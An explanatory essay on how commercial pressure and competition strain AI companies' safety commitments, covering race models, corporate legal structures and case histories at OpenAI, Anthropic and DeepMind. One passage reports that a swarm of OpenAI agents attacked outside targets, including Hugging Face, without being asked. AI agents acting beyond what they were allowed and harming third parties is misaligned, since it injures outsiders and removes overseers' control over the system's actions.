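# Profit, Safety and the Attempts to Bind AI Companies to a Safety Mission

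## Why profit and safety can conflict, and the legal tools for binding a company

A mission commitment is a promise that a company will serve a stated purpose, such as safe artificial intelligence (AI), even at some cost to profit. Several companies that build advanced AI have made one. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, says its mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, declares in its charter that its primary duty is to humanity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote the long-term benefit of humanity into its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates a company under American state law. But building AI takes enormous amounts of capital, and investors expect a return. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compared the three companies' legal structures and found that all rest on the idea that AI matters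 too much to society to be left to purely corporate incentives. Lévesque concludes that all three nonetheless settle conflicts in favour of financial interest.

Profit and safety can conflict when a company doesn't pay for the harm it causes. A factory on a river pays for its machines and workers but not for the fish its pollution kills downstream, so it pollutes more than it would if it had to pay for that damage. Economists call such a cost an externality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. Many of the harms fall on people who are neither the developer nor its customers, and when a harm is diffuse or hard to trace to its source, a company has little financial reason to prevent it.

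### The cost of waiting

A hypothetical lab has a new model ready for release, but its engineers want another six months of safety testing. The delay would cost the lab $3 billion in profit and prevent $10 billion of expected harm, which is the damage from each possible accident multiplied by its probability. The lab would bear only $1 billion of this harm, and other people would bear the remaining $9 billion. The delay is worthwhile for society because it prevents more harm than it costs. But the lab would lose $3 billion to avoid $1 billion of harm, leaving it $2 billion worse off, so a lab that maximises profit would release the model now.

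In general, the lab waits only if sH > C, where H is the expected harm that the delay prevents, s is the share of that harm the lab bears, and C is the delay's cost to the lab. With these figures, the lab's share would have to exceed 30%, but it is 10%. The $3 billion excludes what customers lose by getting a useful model six months late, which could be a lot for a model that helps doctors, for example. Society still gains from the wait as long as that loss is below $7 billion.

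If a second lab is close to releasing a similar model, some of the first lab's customers sign up with the rival during testing and stay there, which costs the first lab another $4 billion. Its cost of waiting is now $7 billion, so waiting is profitable only if the lab would bear more than 70% of the harm. Society's cost is unchanged, because the $4 billion only passes from one company to the other. The rival may also do some of the damage that the delay was meant to prevent. If its model is just as unsafe and causes half of the same harm, the first lab's delay prevents $5 billion of harm instead of $10 billion, and saves the lab itself only $500 million.

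If both labs agreed to wait, neither would lose customers to the other. Each would again weigh $3 billion against $1 billion, plus whatever harm it avoids from the other's model. That calculation would still leave out the harm to everyone else.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, described how competition can lead to a race to the bottom, in which companies cut spending on safety until winning has little value. Many people inside the labs now accept a version of this argument. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international framework for slowing development. Axios reported their view that no lab could risk slowing down alone in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

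Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, built a mathematical model that separates the contest from the externality. Each of N identical labs chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its systems more capable. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all of them, and a commercial prize is likelier to go to a lab that arrives early. Gan then asks how much danger one more month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. If the labs moved together under a common rule, the answer would be r, the monthly rate at which they discount future profit, here 0.25%. For a lab in a race it is

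Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. With three labs this comes to about 8.3% a month, 33 times the figure under a common rule. Discounting supplies 0.25 points of it. Another 0.50 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, and the contest supplies the remaining 7.5. The racing labs get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule they would take 69 months, and the chance would be 6%.

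These percentages describe a scenario, not a measurement. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set κ so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. That choice is the main reason the contest looks so large. The direction of the effect is more robust. With the other inputs fixed, two labs demand 5.0% a month before they will wait, three demand 8.3% and four demand 10.6%. A single lab that holds back achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly.

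Competition need not lead to a race, though. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace. A disaster, which would permanently end both firms' profits, becomes possible once the leading firm's system gets ahead of that knowledge. When the danger is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels, either racing or mutual restraint can be an equilibrium, and when the danger is high enough, racing no longer is but restraint still is. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other responds.

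The result depends on who bears the harm. In the invented example, the lab bears a tenth of it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster destroys the firm, which gives the firm a strong incentive to avoid one. An accident that ruins many other people but leaves the company standing creates no such incentive. Firms' responses also depend on their position in the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a two-player race in which risky moves brought faster progress and a growing private risk, and found that falling behind was what pushed players toward unsafe choices.

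### Customers, liability and reputation

The opposing argument is that safety is good for business. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a "race to the top" in which a company shows that careful development can succeed commercially, and its competitors then have to compete on safety as well.

Customers can change this calculation by paying for reliability. Suppose the extra six months of testing win over hospitals and banks that would otherwise not have signed up, and their contracts bring in $2.5 billion. Waiting is now worth $3.5 billion to the lab against a cost of $3 billion, so with no rival in sight it waits. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives this idea some formal support. Tsoy models a company that provides a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. In one example, the firms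 are travel agencies whose chatbots can damage their reputations by giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider, which is usually the frontier lab's role, may still invest too little because its fees capture only part of the value its safety work creates. The analysis covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophes.

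Liability raises the share of the harm that the lab pays for. If courts made the lab pay for a further $3 billion of the expected damage, it would bear $4 billion in all, and a lone lab would again wait. Lawsuits are already a cost for labs. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) counted a dozen suits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to wrongful death, mental distress and public nuisance. Eight state attorneys general then filed coordinated suits against OpenAI in October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

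Liability cannot make a company pay more than it has. Suppose the $10 billion of expected harm is a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, and the lab has $100 billion in assets. The lab can lose at most $100 billion, whatever a court awards, so its expected loss is $1 billion, the same share it bore at the start. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Developers also use contracts to push responsibility onto the smaller firms that buy their models, according to *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a rule that would make developers pay for catastrophic harm without proof of negligence. Regulatory fines add little. California's law on frontier AI caps financial penalties at $1 million (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*), a three-thousandth of what the delay costs in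 the example. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan adds that liability can backfire, because fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks.

An accident can also cost a lab money by damaging its reputation, even if no court orders it to pay. If the expected cost of losing customers and staff is $1.5 billion, the lab expects to save $2.5 billion by waiting. That is closer to $3 billion but still less, so the lab releases. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that large technology companies advertise their safety measures to set themselves apart. But an accident at one lab can damage the reputation of others. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, compares a major AI accident to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which hurt the whole industry. A lab that gambles on releasing would therefore share the reputational damage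 with more cautious competitors.

Together, the three pressures could be enough to make waiting worthwhile, because the lab would then save or earn $8 billion by waiting, more than the $7 billion it would lose when it has a close rival. So the conflict between profit and safety is a matter of degree, and it varies with the kind of harm. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, concludes from the economic literature that markets back up liability fairly well for small risks and for accidents that hurt a product's own buyers, but poorly for catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Despite the talk of a race to the top, Amodei now wants governments to help companies coordinate limits on speed. The only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was giving outside evaluators continuing access to its work.

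### Whom directors serve

Founders who doubt that the market will reward enough caution can try to change the company instead. Directors and trustees have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act for those they serve. In an ordinary company in Delaware, the state where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, directors serve the stockholders. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), a law firm's commentary, explains that directors may consider employees or the public only as far as this also advances the stockholders' financial interests. In practice, judges do not second-guess careful business decisions made without a conflict of interest. A board that chose the six-month delay could therefore defend it as good for the company's long-term value, but it could not openly give up $2 billion of the stockholders' money to benefit the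 public.

Directors have less discretion when someone offers to buy the company. Under the Revlon doctrine, named after a case about the cosmetics firm, directors who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Twitter. He said Elon Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum.

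A parent company owns another company, its subsidiary, and can normally appoint the subsidiary's directors and set its budget. If a mission exists only in the subsidiary's own rules, a parent that holds all the voting shares can usually change those rules. A parent that has the mission itself can use its control to make the subsidiary serve that mission.

Putting a nonprofit in control of a company is meant to bind the company to a mission, because a nonprofit corporation has no shareholders and its directors owe their duties to its stated purposes. The nonprofit may own for-profit businesses and sell investors shares in them while keeping the right to choose who runs them. The main weakness of this structure is enforcement. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that typically only the directors themselves and the state attorney general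 can sue over a breach of those duties.

Britain's company limited by guarantee serves similar ends. It has no shares. Its members each promise a small fixed sum, often £1, toward its debts if it closes, and they normally elect the directors. It can trade and hire like any other company. Many charities use the form and add a clause to the company's articles that bars it from distributing profits to members. Nobody can take the company over by buying shares, but whoever controls the membership also controls the company.

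In an ordinary trust, a trustee manages property for named beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustee neglects them. A purpose trust has a declared purpose instead of beneficiaries, so someone else, chosen by the trust's founder or a court, must have the power to enforce it. That choice can decide whether the trust works. Stockholders with this power might well sue a trustee who cost them money, but they would have little reason to sue one who allowed a profitable but unsafe product.

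Share classes let a company separate control from ownership. Each class has its own voting and financial rights. Founders can hold shares with ten votes each while the public holds shares with one, or a trust can hold a share that elects directors and pays nothing. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales recommended unequal voting shares as one defence against what they call amoral drift, the gradual loss of a company's social aims under market pressure.

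### The Delaware public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a company that seeks profit and also names at least one public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires its directors to balance three things:

- the stockholders' financial interests;
- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
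- the specific public benefit in the certificate.

The statute does not rank or weight these. A director meets the duty if the decision is informed, free of personal interest, and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. If the invented lab were a PBC, its board would be protected from stockholder suits if it studied the figures and chose to wait, and very probably also if it studied them and released the model.

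The people at risk from the release could not sue in either case. Directors owe them no duty under the public benefit provisions, and only stockholders can claim that a board failed to balance the required interests. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the shares trade on a national exchange, at least $2 million worth if that is less. At a company worth $500 billion, they would need $10 billion of stock before a listing but only $2 million after it. The company must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but it need not publish the report unless its own rules require it.

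A PBC can become an ordinary company without much difficulty. Until 2020, this required two-thirds of its stockholders' votes. Delaware then abolished that special threshold, as Cooley notes, so the change now follows the general rule for amending a certificate, under which the board proposes an amendment and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares approve it. A company can set a higher threshold in its own certificate.

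Courts had said almost nothing about how a public benefit corporation (PBC) works in a sale until July 2026, when a Delaware judge decided *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was running out of cash and accepted a rescue from two of its lenders. The lenders gained the right to convert their debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with the $15.50 per share investors had paid in 2021. Conversion would raise their stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the directors had not looked hard enough for a better deal. The judge dismissed the case, holding that the duty to seek the best price does not fit a law that requires directors to balance three interests. He also held that the plaintiffs had complained only about money and had never alleged that the directors failed to inform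 themselves about the students or the public benefit.

The ruling protects directors who want to serve a PBC's mission by giving the board real freedom to turn down a rich buyer it distrusts, a freedom Gadinis found missing at Twitter. But the board is also free to accept, so scholars cited in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* doubt that the PBC form can hold directors to account if they abandon the public.

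### Money commitments and control commitments

Beyond choosing a legal form, a company can make more specific commitments. A money commitment, such as a cap on investors' profits or a reserved share of computing power, concerns where returns or resources go. A control commitment, such as reserved board seats or a veto, concerns who decides. Anthropic has made both kinds. According to Ortutay, it pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund and gave a trust a single share that carries votes for directors but no economic rights.

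Sending profit to a good cause does not by itself make a company more careful. Suppose the owners of the lone lab in the earlier example have promised 80% of all profit to a charity. Waiting still loses the lab $3 billion and saves it $1 billion.

| | Loses by waiting | Saves by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Investors (20%) | $0.6 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Charity (80%) | $2.4 billion | $0.8 billion |
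| People outside the company | nothing | $9 billion |

The investors and the charity both make more money if the lab releases immediately. This is true whatever fixed percentage of the profits each receives, because the percentage reduces the payoffs from releasing now and from waiting by the same proportion. The $9 billion of harm to outsiders still doesn't appear in anyone's accounts, and a charity that lives on the lab's profits now has a financial reason of its own to favour an early release.

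A profit cap is a partial exception. Investors who have already reached their cap lose nothing more by waiting, so whoever receives the excess bears the whole cost of the delay. A cap can also make coming first less attractive. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses a model of an AI race to examine a related promise, to give away part of any extremely large profits. Gan's formula suggests how large the effect could be. Halving π, the prize's share of what the labs have to gain, has the same effect as halving κ, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49% in Gan's calculation. This works only if the people in charge care less about the prize when it goes to someone else, and if the limit is low enough to reduce what they expect to keep.

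A control commitment can change the decision directly, by giving it to someone who must count the full $10 billion. A director with that duty would wait, regardless of who received the profit. Even with a rival in the market, this director could ignore the $4 billion that moves from one company to the other and consider only how much harm the delay still prevents. But the commitment has to give power over the decision in question, and a right to elect directors does not by itself give the power to stop a release. Gadinis made this point about Anthropic's trust, which cannot settle management's everyday decisions and, if it disagrees with them, has to go through the effort of removing directors.

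## What commercial pressure has done to safety decisions

The invented lab released its model early because waiting cost it more than it saved, but the motives behind real decisions are harder to identify. A company that weakens a safety measure usually has several reasons, and so does one that turns money down. The companies' explanations are self-interested, and many accounts that contradict them come from former employees or anonymous sources. Still, there is enough evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic between 2023 and 2026 to compare what each company promised with what it did.

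### OpenAI's computing pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems far more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. This was an expensive commitment, because the same scarce chips train new models and run ChatGPT for paying customers.

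Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that its allocation never came close to 20%. Tech Brew reports that The New Yorker later put the figure at 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on what the promise meant. Quartz reported that, according to one person, the company never made clear whether the team would get 20% a year for four years or 5% a year. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023 and 300 units a year later. At 20% a year, the team should then have had 20 units, or about 7% of the new total; at 5% a year, it should have had 5 units, or a little under 2%. A share of 1–2% would clearly breach the first version of the promise but come close to fulfilling the second. OpenAI's original announcement promised the computing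 power for the narrower problem of aligning superintelligence, but in a 2024 letter to US senators the company described the pledge more loosely as a commitment to AI safety research, which would let it count the work of other teams.

One likely reason for the refusals is that the product side also wanted the chips. Another is a power struggle inside the company. Sutskever had taken part in the board's brief dismissal of Altman in November 2023, and Goldman (2024) noted that Sutskever seemed to disappear after Altman returned. A team whose leader has just tried to remove the chief executive might struggle to get resources in any organisation, including a charity. Managers may also have thought the chips would do more good in other research.

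Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI folded the team into its wider research. Fortune (2024) reported that several more safety researchers had left by August, including the co-founder John Schulman. When the New Yorker later asked to interview OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction, a company representative seemed not to recognise the term. This is good evidence that OpenAI gave the work much less support than it had led people to expect, but the evidence about its reasons is weaker.

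### Safeguards that depend on rivals

The large labs publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply to a model that has them. Some let a lab lower its safeguards if a rival releases something dangerous. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying it may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

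The October 2024 version of Anthropic's equivalent document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had a similar provision, on the reasoning that Anthropic would add little risk if a rival were already creating the same danger. In that case, Anthropic committed to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Google DeepMind presented the safeguards in its 2025 framework as recommendations for the whole industry, because they protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones.

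The argument has some force, but a reckless rival may only weaken the case for a safeguard, not remove it. In the earlier example, a rival's equally unsafe model cut the harm that the first lab's delay could prevent from $10 billion to $5 billion. The delay cost the lab $3 billion, so society could still gain from it if customers lost less than $2 billion by getting the model late. OpenAI's condition about overall risk deals with this problem in principle, but OpenAI judges whether it has met the condition. Another danger is that labs will copy each other. If one lab lowers its safeguards and a second cites this as a reason to follow, a third can cite both.

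Such a clause suggests that the labs expected competition to strain their commitments, though writing it does not lower any safeguard. Even a lab that cared only about safety might want the same freedom, because a careful company that loses its customers also loses much of its influence over how others build AI.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

The first version of Anthropic's policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they could be and required safeguards for each level. If Anthropic's models became more powerful faster than it could put the safeguards in place, the policy "implicitly" required it to pause training temporarily, according to the original wording quoted by PC Gamer. Some employees were less tentative in conversation, telling outsiders that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus had his crew tie him so that he could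 not steer toward the Sirens.

Anthropic dropped the commitment on February 24, 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect. The new policy relies on published risk reports, a roadmap of safety work and outside reviews. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. TIME magazine reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development, but only if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

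The evidence for competitive pressure is unusually direct in this case because Anthropic itself cited it. The company told Business Insider that its decision to drop the promise reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark Semafor also reported. Blaming rivals is convenient for a company that wants to drop a promise, but it is also embarrassing for Anthropic, which had offered the promise as proof that it would not behave like its rivals.

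Other considerations also favored changing the policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched defined levels of capability to the protections needed to keep risk acceptable. That is hard to do years in advance, and tests of dangerous abilities often give unclear results. A pause by one lab would also have achieved much less than a pause by all of them. The AI commentator Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, but he thinks doing so openly is better than silently breaking them later.

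In October 2026 Anthropic filed a Form S-1, the prospectus for its share listing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as saying that the company will slow development only if the whole industry does, that its core plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Prospectuses are an imperfect guide to what managers intend, because lawyers write them partly to protect companies from disappointed shareholders. But for the same reason, Anthropic would take a legal risk if it misled investors by secretly planning to slow down alone.

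A month later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This commitment is much weaker than the 2023 policy, which named the circumstances for a pause in advance. Now the company's leaders would have to recognise those circumstances at the time, with rivals close behind and a great deal of money at stake.

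### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026 and left the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon's complaint was that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure around it, not that it was fake. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on, because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon also argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

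Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. In a personal reply the next day, he wrote that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Four days after the resignation, Amodei called for a slower pace across the industry, though he did not cite Coxon as a reason for his change of mind. His two reasons were that AI progress had sped up since the summer and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI platform Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to.

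David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on October 3. He blamed OpenAI's culture more than any missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and wrote that rushing from launch to launch left too little room for care. OpenAI usually releases a system, looks for problems, then improves its guardrails. Robinson argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns*, 2026) and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable.

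OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. It had also said in August that it had paused AI training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to a headline on Fortune's *OpenAI* news page. The pause is evidence that the company sometimes gives up time for safety, although it came after the damage.

Robinson worked directly on launches, so his account of the pressure to release deserves more weight than an outsider's. But it doesn't settle whether the pressure led to worse decisions than a slower approach would have. One argument for releasing in stages is that it's safer, because people learn to deal with weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. Two people who left also can't speak for the thousands who stayed, though those who stayed have salaries and shares to lose by speaking out.

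### OpenAI's postponed listing

Altman gave an example of safety taking priority over money in September 2026, when he confirmed that OpenAI would not go public that year. He said in an interview that it would be an "ill-advised moment" to do so, given "everything happening with safety" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He argued that the company needed to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reported that he was happy to do the safety work "as a private company".

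The decision disappointed people with a lot of money at stake. Investors had put more than $180 billion into OpenAI (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*), and a listing would have let some of them sell. Altman's argument is also plausible, because a listed company has many more shareholders who can sue, and its share price falls in public when it delays a product.

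But Stan (2026) notes in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* that 2027 had been the expected listing date for months. In June, Altman was reportedly holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. Ma adds that OpenAI had been watching SpaceX, whose shares jumped after its listing and then quickly fell. In September, safety concerns may also have been a financial reason to delay, because investors were reading about rogue AI agents and a researcher who had resigned in protest, which made it a bad time to sell them shares in an AI company.

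Postponing a listing also doesn't stop OpenAI from training models at full speed. Altman told employees the same week that the company might slow its most advanced work, and actually slowing that work would be much better evidence that safety had come first.

### Mythos and the Pentagon

Anthropic has restricted who can use its models, and for what. In April 2026 it announced that it would not release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. It gave access to a few dozen organisations that run or maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. By November, Anthropic was selling one underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields must apply to use Mythos.

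Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos counts against the claim that commercial pressure always wins, because withholding a finished model costs sales and rivals were working on comparable systems. But the decision also had commercial advantages. Large models are expensive to run and Anthropic was short of chips, and calling a model too dangerous to sell is good publicity. In late May a headline on *Fortune*'s OpenAI news page paired Anthropic's record valuation of $965 billion with the news that Mythos was "coming soon", so investors had evidently not held the restriction against the company.

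The dispute with the Pentagon was riskier. The US military wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because it would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump announced a government-wide ban on Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The Pentagon had threatened the designation before Anthropic gave its final answer, so the company knew much of what it was risking.

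A federal court in California ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech. In September, a divided appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation made under a different law, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors of significant harm to its reputation however the litigation ends. Customers might delay purchases, decide not to buy, or demand extra protection in their contracts.

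This is the strongest evidence that a commercial lab will sometimes accept a loss to keep a principle. Anthropic also stood to benefit from refusing, because many AI researchers object to military work, as Google had learned from protests over its own military contracts, and a company that competes for their labour has a reason to refuse some of it. But those benefits were uncertain in February, while the government's threat was explicit. The dispute also concerned what one customer could do with a model, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic would hold back a model that all its customers wanted.

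### Safety as a selling point

Safety can also help a company compete. Amodei says that when candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei is not a neutral source, but his claim is believable because other labs compete for the same small group of researchers.

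The evidence from customers is more mixed. Anthropic, which earns much of its money from businesses, had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its reputation for caution did not prevent this, though it may not have caused it. Growth slowed in that quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes to a period of weaker models from Anthropic when OpenAI had an impressive new one. If he's right, buyers responded to a difference in capability within months, but nobody has shown that they respond as quickly to a difference in safety.

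Businesses also take safety to mean mainly the avoidance of low-level errors, the kind Tsoy's model covers. A bank, for example, wants an AI system that keeps client data private and doesn't invent figures, but it has much less reason to pay extra for protection against catastrophes. The Pentagon dispute shows that a principled refusal can also make some customers nervous.

### Profit, rivals and cause

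No lab can be observed both with and without investors, so these decisions can't show what a company would have done if no money had been at stake. The closest comparison is Anthropic in February 2026, when the same leaders gave up the promise to pause and held out against the Pentagon within days of each other. Commercial pressure was strong in both cases, so it can't fully explain either decision.

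The likely financial losses may explain part of the difference. A pause would have stopped work on the company's next products for an unknown length of time while its rivals kept going. Refusing the Pentagon put one large customer at risk, along with others who might follow. On this view, a lab keeps its principles when it can bear the financial loss. That would also fit most of the other cases, including the postponed listing and the restricted release of Mythos, but it is only an inference from a handful of decisions.

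The labs' own explanations also have more to do with rivals than with shareholders. A charity that wanted to stay at the frontier would face the same rivals, and might decide that pausing alone was pointless for the same reasons Anthropic gave. In Gan's model, competition for the prize accounts for most of the labs' reluctance to wait. Profit still matters, because it makes the prize valuable and because labs need investors' money to buy chips. But if competition did most of the harm to safety decisions, a legal structure that protects directors from their shareholders would solve only part of the problem.

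The public record is also uneven. Companies advertise the money they turn down, and people who resign in protest describe what went wrong. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, but outsiders have no list of the times it chose the revenue. The evaluators Anthropic has started to embed in the company could help if they see the safety requests that managers refuse as well as the ones they grant, and are free to publish what they find.

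## The conditions DeepMind set when Google bought it

DeepMind tried to bind a commercial owner to a safety mission before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and its only chance was during its own sale. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the company in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Hassabis told employees that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought this was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. Then large companies began to compete for AI researchers. In late 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, auctioned himself and two graduate students to Google for $44 million. DeepMind also bid but quickly dropped out. According to *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), Hassabis decided he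 had no choice but to sell.

### Two bidders

Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind, and Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating. Metz and colleagues report that the founders insisted on two conditions: nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee its AGI. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered the founders a bigger payout but refused the conditions. Google accepted them and bought the company in January 2014. It never disclosed the price, but figures in news reports ranged from just over $500 million to $650 million.

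Facebook's bid gave the founders leverage. To win, Google had to match the money or offer something that Facebook wouldn't, and accepting the founders' conditions was probably cheaper. The conditions would hardly affect Google until an army wanted to buy DeepMind's technology or the lab came close to AGI, which most people in 2014 thought was decades away.

Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, gave The Guardian a similar account on the record. He said Google's offer "wasn't the best one on the table in pure financial terms" and that DeepMind chose it partly because Google had promised a neutral ethics and safety board. Tallinn added that he didn't know the details of the negotiations. But Hassabis has since discussed with Fortune why he sold to Google despite a higher offer from Meta, then called Facebook, so the claim that DeepMind turned down a higher offer is fairly secure.

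The founders had other reasons to prefer Google. According to Hodson's 2019 magazine investigation, *DeepMind and Google*, Google could supply cash and enormous computing power, and it agreed to run DeepMind as a separate entity. Its offer was lower than Facebook's, but Hodson calculates that early investors still made a 5,000% return. Turning down Facebook's money is better evidence of the founders' sincerity than a mission statement, but it doesn't show how much they would have given up for the ethics board alone.

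The founders' bargaining position was also temporary. Once Google owned DeepMind, they could no longer threaten to sell it to Facebook or anyone else. From then on, the conditions depended on whatever the two companies had put in writing and how much Google wanted to keep DeepMind's staff.

### The written terms

The public learned of the ethics board from a leak. On January 26, 2014, *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) cited two people familiar with the deal as saying that Google had agreed to the board to ensure that nobody abused the technology. Hassabis soon confirmed that he was setting it up. In a profile from that year, quoted by 9to5Google, he said that DeepMind was still playing Atari games but was "on the first rungs of the ladder". The profile described the board as inside Google, which sounds less independent than the condition reported by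 Metz and colleagues.

The scope of the weapons promise is unclear. Metz and colleagues describe a ban on military uses, while TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* describes a pledge against "military or weapons purposes", and other descriptions add surveillance. These differences matter because an army could still use DeepMind's software to schedule truck repairs if only weapons were banned, and a police force could use it to track protesters if only military uses were. The promise also covered only DeepMind's technology, so once researchers from the two companies worked together, someone would have to decide what counted as DeepMind's. TIME reported in 2025 that the pledge was "no more", and Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, describes a Pentagon deal that Google later signed without restrictions on autonomous weapons.

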